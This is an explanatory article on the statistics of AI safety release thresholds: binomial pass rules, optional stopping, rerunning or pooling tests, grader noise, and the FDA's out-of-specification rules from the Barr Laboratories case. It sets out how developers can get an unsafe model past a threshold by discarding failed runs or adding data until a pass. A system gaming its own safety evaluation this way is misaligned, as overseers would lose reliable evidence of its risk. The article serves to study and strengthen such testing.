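# Optional stopping and repeated testing of AI models against a release threshold

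## How a safety test can pass a model that should fail

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test each new model for safety before releasing it. In a typical test, the developer sends the model a few hundred prompts that request something harmful. A grader, sometimes a person but often another AI model, marks each response as harmful or acceptable, and the developer counts the harmful ones. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes such results before deployment, and regulators have begun to treat them as a main basis for oversight.

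A release threshold is the test result a model must reach before the developer may release it, for instance "no more than 2% harmful responses". The same unchanged model can score 2.5% on one run and 1.75% on the next, so a developer who may rerun the test, or alter the model slightly and try again, has more than one chance to pass. Statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called optional stopping, in which a researcher checks the results as they accumulate and stops when they look good enough. How much repeated testing weakens the threshold depends on how much evidence a single run provides, which is less than the score suggests.

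### Two pass rules on a 400-prompt test

Every model has a true failure rate, the share of its responses that would be harmful over an endless supply of prompts of the same kind. A test gives only an observed failure rate from a limited sample. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the release decision as a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is at or above the limit, and the developer may release the model only if the test result would be unlikely if that were true.

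A false pass happens when a model passes the test even though its true failure rate is above the limit. The error rate, or alpha, is the highest chance of a false pass that the test's designer accepts, often 5% by convention. Power is the chance that a model that is safe enough passes. When power is low, the developer withholds more models that would have been safe enough to release.

Suppose the limit is 2% harmful responses and the test has 400 independent prompts. If the model's true failure rate is p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing at most c failures is

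P(at most c failures) = Σ C(400, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(400 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, c,

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of 400.

The obvious way to apply the limit is the score rule, which passes a model if its observed failure rate is at or below 2%, or 8 failures or fewer in 400 responses. A model with a true failure rate of 3% should fail, and on average it produces 12 harmful responses in 400. But it has a 6.5% chance of producing exactly 8, a 4.3% chance of exactly 7, a 2.5% chance of exactly 6, and about a 1.9% chance of fewer than 6, so it passes about 15% of the time.

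Under the certificate rule, a model passes only if the data rule out, at a stated error rate, a true failure rate at or above the limit. The cut-off is based on how likely a model with a true failure rate of exactly 2%, the limit, is to have only a few failures. The probability is 0.03% for no failures, 0.25% for one, 1.0% for two and 2.8% for three, or about 4% in total. Allowing a fourth failure would raise the total to nearly 10%, so at an error rate of 5% the rule allows three failures. A model with a higher true failure rate is even less likely to pass. The harm check in *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns AI recommendations in medicine, also uses a cut-off on a count to limit the chance of a false pass.

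| True failure rate | Passes under the score rule (8 failures allowed) | Passes under the certificate rule (3 failures allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% | 43% |
| 2% | 59% | 4% |
| 3% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 2% | under 0.01% |

The score rule passes a model with a true failure rate just above the 2% limit 59% of the time, so its error rate is 59%. The certificate rule instead often fails models that should pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, passes only 43% of the time. Testing with more prompts reduces this problem. With 1,000 prompts, the certificate rule allows 12 failures, and the 1% model passes about 79% of the time while the error rate stays under 5%.

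Kaur disagrees with some critics of safety testing who conclude from numbers like these that the tests are close to worthless, and for limits of the size used here the arithmetic supports Kaur. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at a 5% error rate takes 299 prompts without a single failure, and ruling out 2% takes 149. But a test of this size cannot certify anything about rare catastrophes, because ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts without a failure. In *Membrane* (2026), which tests a safety filter for AI agents, one filter let through none of 320 harmful prompts, yet the 95% interval for the rate it lets through still reaches up to 1.2%.

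### "No harm detected" against "safety shown"

A developer can also release the model unless the data prove that it is worse than the limit. On the 400-prompt test, with 5% as the standard of proof, this rule blocks a model only if it fails 14 or more times, so a model with a true failure rate of 3% passes 68% of the time. With 100 prompts, the same model passes 92% of the time, because a small test seldom proves that a model is worse than the limit. A developer can therefore make release more likely by testing less. Under the certificate rule, no model can pass a 100-prompt test, since a model at the 2% limit would have no failures about 13% of the time.

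Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) measured this gap by simulation in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They studied upgrades to a model already in service, where the new version may not score worse than the old one by more than a small tolerance on any of several slices (categories such as languages or customer groups). They gave the new version a true drop of 0.022 on one slice, against a tolerance of 0.02, and made it better than the old version on all the others. Each slice had 512 test examples, and they ran 20,000 trials. With 32 slices, the rule "release unless some slice shows significant harm" released the harmful version in 99.7% of trials. The rule "release only if every slice shows the drop to be within tolerance", at a 5% error rate, released it in 2.6%. Comparing observed scores with the tolerance, the counterpart of the score rule, released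 it in about 41%.

Under the no-detected-harm rule, the harmful release rate rose from 92.7% with one slice to 98.9% with eight. Each added slice is another chance of a false alarm, so a tester who wants few false alarms requires stronger evidence of harm in every slice, which makes it easier for a harmful model to pass.

A drop of 0.022 against a tolerance of 0.02 is arguably hardly a defect, which is partly why the 99.7% is so dramatic. Zhang and colleagues also work through a case where the harm is large, with a true drop of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule still releases that model 56% of the time, while the certificate releases it less than 0.1% of the time. But when they tried the certificate on small image-recognition networks with only 35 to 37 test examples per class, it rejected every proposed upgrade, including ones from a further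 training run that had raised average accuracy.

This mistake appears in published safety claims, at least those about dangerous abilities. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* applies one-sided, certificate-style tests to published results. It finds that several widely cited reports that a model lacks an ability are underpowered at the thresholds their own policy claims imply.

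### What varies between runs

The binomial calculation covers one source of chance variation, which 400 prompts ended up in the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* lists others: the wording of prompts, randomness in the model's word choices, and disagreement among graders. The machines that run the test are another source.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A release decision nearly always concerns the wider population, and asking the same questions again improves that estimate only a little. In the code-writing tests in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), repeated runs on the same problems narrowed the uncertainty interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median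 model. Asking 100 prompts four times therefore gives less information than asking 400 different prompts, and entering the results in the binomial formula as if they came from 400 different prompts gives an error rate that is too low.

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Language models usually choose each word at random, favoring likelier words, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely ones. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got different verdicts (refused, partly answered, answered) in different runs. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest word, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences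 in the hardware and noise in the grader. The problem isn't limited to small models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators from a group of governments, also warns that answers can vary at temperature zero.

Results on single prompts can change between runs without moving the total much. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), three runs of the same 60 safety cases on one AI agent gave a fairly steady overall failure rate, and 16 of 30 risk categories had identical counts each time. The steadiness of the total depends on how failures are spread over the prompts. Suppose two models each have a true failure rate of 3%. If 12 of the 400 prompts always make the first model fail and the rest never do, rerunning those prompts gives 12 failures every time, so the developer gains nothing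 by repeating the test. If 120 prompts each make the second model fail one time in ten, the average is also 12, but the count has a standard deviation of about 3.3, nearly as large as with 400 fresh prompts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents, based on more than 500 test runs of 14 models in which the same agent often got different results on the same task.

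Disagreement among graders may be the biggest source of noise that the usual error bars leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI graders classify 141 fixed responses as safe or unsafe under varied instructions and temperatures, over 50,000 gradings in all. Disagreement between graders over particular items made up 44% of the variance, while the wording of the grader's instructions and its temperature made up less than 5% each. Most of the responses were plainly safe. The graders disagreed on the roughly 6% that were borderline, and those cases decide the result of a test with a 2% limit.

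A grader can also be consistently biased, and testing more prompts doesn't correct this. According to Feng and colleagues, the reported failure rate equals the grader's false-alarm rate plus the true failure rate times the difference between the grader's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If a grader misses three in ten harmful responses and never raises a false alarm, a model with a true failure rate of 3% appears to fail 2.1% of the time, and its chance of passing the score rule rises from 15% to 54%. They propose measuring the grader's two rates on a small set of human-labelled responses, adjusting the pass mark to match, and adding a margin for the uncertainty in those measurements.

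Computing infrastructure matters mostly for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the memory and processor limits moved one model's score on a coding benchmark by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest settings. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that scores changed with the time of day, but they didn't measure it. These tests measure coding skill, and the size of the effect on safety tests remains unclear.

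### A study of repeated answers

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) examines what a few samples per prompt can miss. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. To imitate normal practice, Broadwater first took three answers per prompt at temperature zero, and then took 100 per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

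On the shallow test, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With deeper sampling, every model failed some of the time, and the share of prompts without a single failure fell for every model. Over 9,000 answers each, Gemma gave harmful ones 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. When Broadwater also counted gibberish and answers to requests the model should have declined, the figures rose to 19.5% and 7.8%. With a 2% limit, GPT-OSS would pass under the narrow definition of failure and fail under the broad one, so a developer has to choose the definition before seeing the results.

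Part of the headline finding is arithmetic. A prompt that defeats a model one time in twenty will produce no failures in three tries 86% of the time, but in 100 tries less than 1% of the time, so the share of prompts with no failures has to fall as sampling deepens. A shallow test need not understate the average failure rate, though. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, gives an average failure rate of about 14% on the three-answer test, with one model near 32%, and even that model had no failures on roughly two-thirds of the prompts. The three-answer test detected failures, but it couldn't distinguish safe prompts from those that cause occasional failures.

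Broadwater's percentages are better as an illustration than as a guide to the newest systems, because the models tested are small or, by late 2026, old. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 barely changed the failure rates of three of the models but lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8% to 3%. Broadwater also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but admits that shared server conditions could violate this assumption, which would make the error bars too narrow.

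### Which way repetition errs

Repeating a test can make it stricter or laxer, depending on what the test looks for and which result the developer keeps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes tests of whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend from tests of what it could enable someone to do, such as break into a computer network.

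In a test for dangerous abilities, a high score is the bad result. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines such a test as one that produces an upper bound on how much harm the model could do in deployment. Keeping the highest score over many attempts suits that purpose and matches the threat, because a criminal can try more than once. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' disclosures and found that Anthropic reported hacking challenges as "pass@30", where a challenge counts as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, while OpenAI used 12 attempts. A model that solves a challenge one time in twenty would usually fail a single attempt, but it would have an almost four in five chance of counting as capable after 30.

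Using the highest score is cautious, but the model could still score higher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. More attempts bring that bound closer to the true worst case.

For tests of harmful behaviour, a developer can be cautious in the same way and count a prompt as failed if any of several answers is harmful. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tests models on 50 harmful requests with and without added agent software. Both this count and the plain average over three runs show a large loss of safety, but the size of the loss differs between them. The limit has to change with the counting method. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time on every prompt fails about 3% of prompts when any of three answers can fail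 it, so a 2% limit meant for single answers would wrongly block it. Even with the stricter count, a few runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety. An agent that fails a task one time in five has a 41% chance of getting through four runs without a failure. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents that uses four runs, explicitly cautions against treating zero failures as proof of safety.

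A developer who keeps only the best run of a behaviour test is more likely to release a model that should fail. The low count is partly luck, and the discarded runs contained the evidence of that. On the 400-prompt test, each extra run with fresh prompts gives a model with a true rate of 3% another chance of about 15% of passing under the score rule. Repeated runs are much less likely to get a model past the certificate rule, but its 4% chance of passing a model exactly at the limit also applies to a single run, and that chance rises if the developer may try again.

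## Repeating the test on an unchanged model

A developer whose model fails the 400-prompt test can repeat the test in two ways. The developer can discard the failed run and start over, which is a rerun in the strict sense, or keep the failed run, add more responses and check the total again. Either way, the developer can announce that further testing brought the model within the limit, but the two methods affect the chance of a false pass very differently. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 15% chance of passing the score rule in a single run. Ten runs, with the failed ones discarded, raise that chance to about 81%. Adding the same amount of data in batches, and checking the total after each batch, raises it to about 17%.

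### Starting over and discarding the failed run

Let a be the chance that a model passes a single run. The model then fails that run with probability 1 − a, and if the runs are independent of one another, it fails all of k runs with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^k.

For the 3% model under the score rule, a is 0.151. The chance of failing five runs in a row is 0.849^5, or 0.44, so the model passes at least once in five runs about 56% of the time. A developer who reruns the test until the model passes needs 1/a runs on average, or about 6.6.

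| Runs, with failed ones discarded | 3% model, score rule | 2% model, certificate rule | 3% model, certificate rule | 1% model, certificate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4% | 0.2% | 43% |
| 2 | 28% | 8% | 0.4% | 68% |
| 5 | 56% | 19% | 1% | 94% |
| 10 | 81% | 34% | 2% | over 99% |

The certificate rule rarely passes a model that is clearly too harmful. Even with ten runs, the 3% model has only a 2% chance of passing at least once. But for a model exactly at the limit, the chance of wrongly passing grows from 4% in one run to about 34% in ten, so a developer who reruns the test freely cannot accurately advertise a 5% error rate.

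The last column shows a legitimate reason to rerun the test. The certificate rule fails a 1% model more often than not, so a developer with good grounds for thinking the model safe will suspect bad luck, and will often be right. Five runs raise the 1% model's chance of release from 43% to 94%, but they also raise the error rate from 4% to 19%.

Discarding failed runs distorts the published score as well as the verdict. When the 3% model passes a run under the score rule, that run has about 7 failures on average, so the developer reports a failure rate of roughly 1.7% instead of the true 3%. Readers can't tell from "7 failures in 400" whether the result came from the first run or the sixth.

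When a is small, the formula gives slightly less than k times a. That product is an upper bound even if the runs are not independent. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, derive this bound for tests that compare two versions of a website or an advertisement. If each of d checks has at most a chance α of a false positive, the chance of at least one is at most dα, and it reaches dα only if the false positives never coincide. For ten runs under the certificate rule, the upper bound is 41%, compared with 34% if the runs are independent.

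### Pooling the runs

The developer can instead count every run. Suppose five runs of the 3% model give 12, 14, 9, 13 and 8 failures. The last run alone passes at exactly 2%, but the five together contain 56 failures in 2,000 responses, or 2.8%, which clearly fails.

The score rule allows 40 failures in 2,000 responses, and the 3% model produces 60 on average. It has about a 0.4% chance of staying at or under 40, compared with a 56% chance of passing at least one of five separate runs. Both cases use the same responses and differ only in whether the developer discards any of them.

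Pooling also helps a developer whose model is safe. Over 2,000 responses, the certificate rule allows 29 failures and has an error rate of about 4%, and a model with a 1% failure rate passes about 98% of the time. If the developer instead does five separate runs and discards the failed ones, that model has a 94% chance of passing and the error rate is 19%. A developer who can do five runs therefore does better on both measures by planning one large test.

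Developers who want a verdict for each run, perhaps because each run takes a day and covers a different set of prompts, can require several passes instead of one. Bax and colleagues show that if each result has error rate α, a test that needs r positive results out of d has an error rate of at most dα/r, however the results depend on one another. When the runs are independent, the error rate is much lower than that bound. The 3% model passes at least three runs out of five under the score rule only 2.7% of the time. Pooling the runs lowers this to 0.4%, because it uses the number of failures, whereas a pass or fail verdict treats a run with 9 failures the same as a run with 20.

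All of these figures depend on the developer choosing the number of runs beforehand. If the developer instead pools the data after each run and stops at the first total that passes, that case needs a separate calculation.

### When reruns resemble one another

The formula for k runs assumes that each run is a fresh draw. This is reasonable if the developer uses 400 new prompts each time, but questionable if the developer reuses the same 400. In that case, how much a rerun helps depends on how many prompts get a different verdict from one run to the next.

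Rerunning the test never lets a model pass if it always fails on the same 12 prompts. If the model instead fails one time in ten on each of 120 prompts, reruns help it almost as much as fresh prompts would. In an intermediate case, the model always fails on 6 prompts and fails one time in ten on each of 60 others, which again averages 12 failures. To pass under the score rule, it must fail on at most 2 of those 60, which happens 5.3% of the time.

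| Prompts used in each run | Passes 1 run | Passes within 5 | Passes within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 fresh prompts, true failure rate 3% | 15% | 56% | 81% |
| Same 400: 120 fail one time in ten | 14% | 53% | 78% |
| Same 400: 6 always fail, 60 fail one time in ten | 5% | 24% | 42% |
| Same 400: 12 always fail | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reusing prompts never makes a false pass more likely than the formula gives. Let A be the chance that the model passes on one particular set of prompts. The chance of a pass within k reruns on that set is 1 − (1 − A)^k. This curve flattens as A rises, so its average over many possible sets is at most the value the formula gives for the average A. If the 3% model is fully deterministic, it passes every time on about 15% of prompt sets and never on the other 85%, so the chance of a false pass stays at about 15% however often the developer repeats the test. A repeat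 on the same prompts is also nearly worthless as confirmation, because a nearly deterministic model that passed by luck in the choice of prompts will pass again.

Larsen's data on refusals suggest that even tests at temperature zero are closer to the middle case than to the deterministic one. In the middle case, about 25 of the 60 uncertain prompts, or 6% of all 400 prompts, would change verdict at least once in five runs. Larsen's range was 5% to 12% at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The comparison is rough, because Larsen also counted changes between a refusal and a partial answer. At least 9 of the 81 changes that one model showed at temperature zero came from the grader alone.

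Stability also varied widely with the subject of the prompts. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same verdict. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A developer could probably get a copyright test to pass fairly easily by rerunning it, but would gain almost nothing from rerunning a self-harm test.

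A test result can change even when the model's answers don't. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes regrading the same answers on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI model judges the quality of answers. The regrading changed 21.2% of the individual verdicts but moved the total by only about a point. A point would be a lot on a test with a 2% limit, but I expect safety totals to move less, because most answers to harmful requests are plain refusals, while judging which answers are better involves many close calls.

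Scores can swing much further on tests where a few hard items decide the result. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports three runs of several models on the same eight programming contests, with each model's results converted into a chess-style rating. MiniMax-M2 scored about 1,832 on the first run, 1,503 on the second and 1,483 on the third, because it solved different problems each time. If the pass mark were 1,800, the model would have passed if its developer kept only the best run. Kimi K2's three ratings were within 30 points of each other, so how much a rerun can help also depends on the model.

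Agents' scores may vary more from run to run than those of models that answer in one step. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes software that finds patients' personal details in clinical notes. Over five identical trials at temperature zero, the accuracy score (on a scale from 0 to 1) had a standard deviation of 0.002 for a single-step setup and 0.018 for an agent that checked its own work. The two setups used different models, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

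Testers can't see everything that changes between reruns. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies one such change that earlier work had missed. Some systems insert the current date into the hidden instructions that come before the user's prompt, so a rerun the next day uses a slightly different input.

### Adding data and watching the total

Extending a failed run and testing again raises the error rate, though it looks much more respectable than discarding the run. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard adding participants and retesting as a legitimate way to gain power, without realising this. The same temptation exists in robotics, where a test may consist of 10 to 60 physical trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to a finished fixed-size test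 and testing again is p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of exactly 2% on the safety test, and the developer applies the certificate rule to the first 400 responses. The rule allows three failures. If the model does not pass, the developer adds 400 responses and applies the rule to all 800, where it allows nine failures. Each check alone has an error rate of about 4%. The model has a 6.8% chance of passing at least one of the two checks, compared with 8.0% for two separate runs.

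The increase is smaller because the two checks share data. Half of the 800 responses come from the first check, which the model failed. A model with many failures in that half usually still has too many in the total, and one with ten or more cannot pass the second check. Sharing data doesn't remove the problem, though, because the developer still has two chances to stop on a good result, while a bad result at the first check doesn't end the test.

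In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out how the error grows with repeated looks at the data. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, credit them with the figure of 14% for five tests at a nominal 5%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a fuller list of figures for a trial of two equally effective treatments with equally spaced looks. For comparison, the right-hand column below shows the results of the rerun formula for the same 5% test.

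| Number of tests at the 5% level | Accumulating data, all kept | Fresh data each time, failures discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Pocock's figures assume measurements that follow a normal distribution. The error rates for counts are somewhat lower. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) describes a simulation of the coin-tossing case from the 1969 paper, with a test after every toss of a fair coin. In 10,000 simulated experiments, the test had wrongly found the coin unfair in 17% by 50 tosses, 23% by 100 and 26% by 150. The rate at 100 tosses is well below the 37% for 100 looks at normal data. A count moves in whole steps, so the cut-off at each look usually has an error rate somewhat under 5%, and no result in the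 first five tosses is extreme enough to reject. For the same reason, the certificate rule's error rate at each look is usually somewhat below its nominal level.

This was ordinary practice in medicine for years. Pocock received survey replies from 40 cancer trials, and in 33 of them the investigators had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. McPherson had warned clinicians in 1974, in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The note's remedy, a stricter cut-off at each of a planned number of looks, became the basis of group sequential designs. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, attribute the slow uptake partly to computing, because interim data were seldom available in time to analyse.

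Wetterslev and colleagues give an example of an unplanned stop. Four trials had tested whether cooling patients after cardiac arrest saves lives, and their combined result just reached the 5% level. International guidelines recommended cooling for ten years, and in that time nobody ran another randomised trial of cooling against no cooling. A larger trial then compared target temperatures of 33 °C and 36 °C, and when its results were added to the total, the effect was no longer significant. Wetterslev and colleagues suggest that the 5% level had served as an unofficial stopping boundary. This sequence is what the arithmetic predicts, but one reversal can't prove that repeated looking caused the first result, since small trials go wrong in other ways too.

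Under the score rule, adding data helps a bad model far less. Checks at 800 and 1,200 responses raise the 3% model's chance of passing from 15.1% to 16.7% and then 17.0%. Later checks add almost nothing because the observed failure rate settles towards 3%. This holds only if the first batch is reasonably large. If the developer applied the rule after every response, the 3% model would pass on the first one 97% of the time, because one response without a failure gives an observed failure rate of zero.

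### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Statisticians call the case in the last row of the table, where the error reaches 100%, "sampling to a foregone conclusion." In the safety test, a developer who keeps applying the certificate rule to a growing total, with no limit on the number of looks, will eventually pass a model whose true failure rate is exactly 2%.

We can see why by measuring how far the number of failures falls below what a model with a 2% failure rate should produce, in standard deviations. With large samples, the certificate rule passes a model when this figure exceeds about 1.64. For a model exactly at the limit, the figure averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, however much data the developer collects. But it keeps fluctuating as data accumulates, and by the law of the iterated logarithm its largest excursions grow like √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of responses.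 That expression grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so the figure eventually crosses 1.64, or any other fixed value.

A rougher argument gives the same answer. Suppose the developer checks the total at 400 responses, then at 40,000, then at 4 million. At each check after the first, 99% of the data are new, so each check is almost a fresh test with a nearly 5% chance of a pass. With enough checks, the model will eventually pass. But each check needs a hundred times as much data as the one before, which explains why it takes a thousand looks for the error rate in Pocock's list to exceed one half.

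The certainty applies only to a model exactly at the limit. For the 3% model, the figure drifts down to an average of about −1.4 at 400 responses and −7 at 10,000, so a late pass becomes practically impossible. The harm from this kind of false pass is therefore modest, since a model at 2.0% is hardly more dangerous than one at 1.9%. However, the developer can no longer quote the 5% error rate.

Starting over has no such protection. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a general result that covers it. They study AI systems that draft an answer, have it scored, revise it and repeat until the score looks good enough to release the answer. Their proposition on naive stopping concerns a system that computes a significance level p_t at each step t and releases as soon as p_t is at or below α. Suppose the task is one the system cannot reliably solve, so that it ought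 not to release anything. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of p_t reaching α at step t is at least c_t. Then the chance of a false release by step T is at least

1 − exp(−(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T)).

If the sum of the c_t grows without limit, a false release is certain in the end.

The bound holds because the chance of getting past step t without a release is at most 1 − c_t, so the chance of getting past all T steps without one is at most the product of these terms. Since 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x), that product is at most e^(−(c_1 + … + c_T)).

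For independent reruns of the certificate rule on a model at the limit, every c_t equals 0.041. The error rate over ten runs is therefore at least 33.6% and, by the ceiling of k times a, at most 41%. The exact formula gives 34.2%, very close to the lower bound.

Cho and Sun conclude that even tiny risks at each step accumulate under repeated monitoring. This is true only if the floor c_t holds after every possible history, and in two of the cases above it doesn't. If the same 12 prompts always fail, the chance of passing the next rerun is zero. If the developer keeps all the data, a first batch with ten failures rules out a pass at 800 responses, and a model at the limit has a first batch that bad 28% of the time. With accumulating data, a false pass is certain because the running total fluctuates randomly, and Cho and Sun's bound doesn't establish this. Their remedy is an e-process, which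 combines the evidence from all the steps and stays valid whenever the system stops.

If a developer uses fresh prompts for each run and discards the failed runs, a model that can pass at all has the same chance of passing every time. A model with a true failure rate of 4%, twice the limit, has a 2% chance of passing one run under the score rule, so the developer would need about 50 runs on average to get a pass.

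## When a failed run may be set aside: the rule in drug manufacturing

Some failed runs should be set aside. If the grading software breaks halfway through a test and marks every remaining response as harmful, the score doesn't measure the model's behavior, and the developer should fix the fault and test again. But a developer who wants to release a model has a motive to find such faults, and each failed run set aside for a poor reason gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

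Drug manufacturers have argued for decades over when a failed test may be set aside. Before a company sells a batch of tablets, its laboratory measures properties such as the amount of active ingredient, and the results must fall within a set range, often 90% to 110% of the amount on the label. A result outside the range, called "out of specification", may mean that the batch is bad or that the laboratory made a mistake. The company would much prefer to find a laboratory mistake. In the United States, the rule on when a company may disregard such a result grew out of a 1993 court case.

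### The Barr Laboratories case

Barr Laboratories made about sixty generic drugs in New Jersey and New York. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised its testing in 1989 and 1991, and made more than a hundred further criticisms in 1992. The agency sued, and Judge Wolin (1993) ruled on the case, *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*

Barr used to disregard a failing result once a repeat test passed, often without looking for a cause. By the time of the trial, it had a written procedure for chemical tests. The laboratory first looked for a mistake. If it found none, two other analysts each retested the same sample. If both results were within the range, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was also within the range. If the average was outside the range, Barr tested a new sample from the batch.

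The FDA argued that a single failing result, even from one tablet in a million, fails the batch unless the company can invalidate that result. Barr argued that a batch has not failed until further tests confirm the first result. Wolin rejected both positions and set limits on four practices.

Wolin defined a retest as another test of the same laboratory sample, and allowed it only once an investigation was under way. If the investigation finds an analyst's mistake, a few retests can replace the spoiled result. If it finds no cause, the company needs more retests to show whether the failing result was a fluke. Wolin left the number to scientific judgment but required a stopping point set in advance, at which the company must reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory. Barr's procedure failed because it applied the same two retests to every product, whatever its history. When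 the investigation traces the problem to manufacturing, such as too short a mixing time, the first result was genuine and retesting can't improve the tablets.

Resampling means going back to the batch for new material. Wolin allowed it only with evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative, for example because an employee had taken every tablet from the start of the production run. Averaging was acceptable for some purposes, but it can hide failures. Results of 89, 89 and 92 pass because they average 90, although two of the three fail on their own. The last practice was the outlier test, a statistical check for values far from the others. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets testing standards for drugs, expressly allowed this test for biological tests but did not mention it for chemical ones, and Wolin interpreted the omission as a prohibition.

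The FDA asked for a recall of 15 batches, and Wolin ordered the recall of 12. Barr had released eight of these because a new sample passed, after both the first test and the retests had failed. Another of the 12 was a batch of aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets tested contained 64.8% of the labelled codeine, below the 75% minimum for any single tablet. Barr tested fifty more, found them all acceptable, and released the batch. Wolin saw no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative, and the product had a history of tablets with uneven content.

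When a test is meant to find variation among tablets, fifty good results don't show that a bad one was a measurement error. Similarly, a harmful response in a language model's safety test is a real output of the model, even if fifty other responses are harmless.

Wolin spared three batches. One had failed a requirement that, the FDA conceded, did not yet apply when Barr made the batch. For the other two, Barr had documented mistakes by its analysts, such as departures from the testing protocol, and then obtained passing results with the correct method. One of those two had also shown bad capsule weights, which Barr dismissed on statistical grounds without evidence of a mistake, so Wolin was a little more lenient than the stated rule.

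### The FDA's procedure

FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993), published five months after the ruling, recommended the ruling to inspectors as a guide, though not as binding precedent. FDA issued fuller guidance as a draft in 1998 and in final form in 2006. According to *FDA updates guidance on evaluating out-of-specification results for drugs* (Eglovitch, 2022), the May 2022 revision made minor editorial changes and clarified the passages on outliers and averaging. The current version, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is not legally binding, but it interprets regulations that are.

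The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the prepared samples and reports the failed result to a supervisor. Together they go through the method, and the supervisor examines the raw data, repeats the calculations, and checks the instruments and chemicals. Where possible, they re-examine the original solutions, since a faulty instrument may give a different reading the second time. An analyst who spills a sample must document the spill at once and may not finish the analysis just to see the result.

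The laboratory may invalidate a result only if its staff observed and documented an event during testing that they can reasonably conclude caused that result. If they have clear evidence of such an event, the retest replaces the first result, and the company keeps the original data with an explanation.

Without such evidence, the company opens a full investigation. Its quality department reviews the manufacturing records and may order retests, often by a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. The company must set the maximum number of retests in advance in a written procedure, and may not change it in response to the results. After the last permitted retest, the company evaluates the batch and, if the results are unsatisfactory, rejects it or holds it for further investigation. After a rejection, the company may run any number of tests to find out what went wrong.

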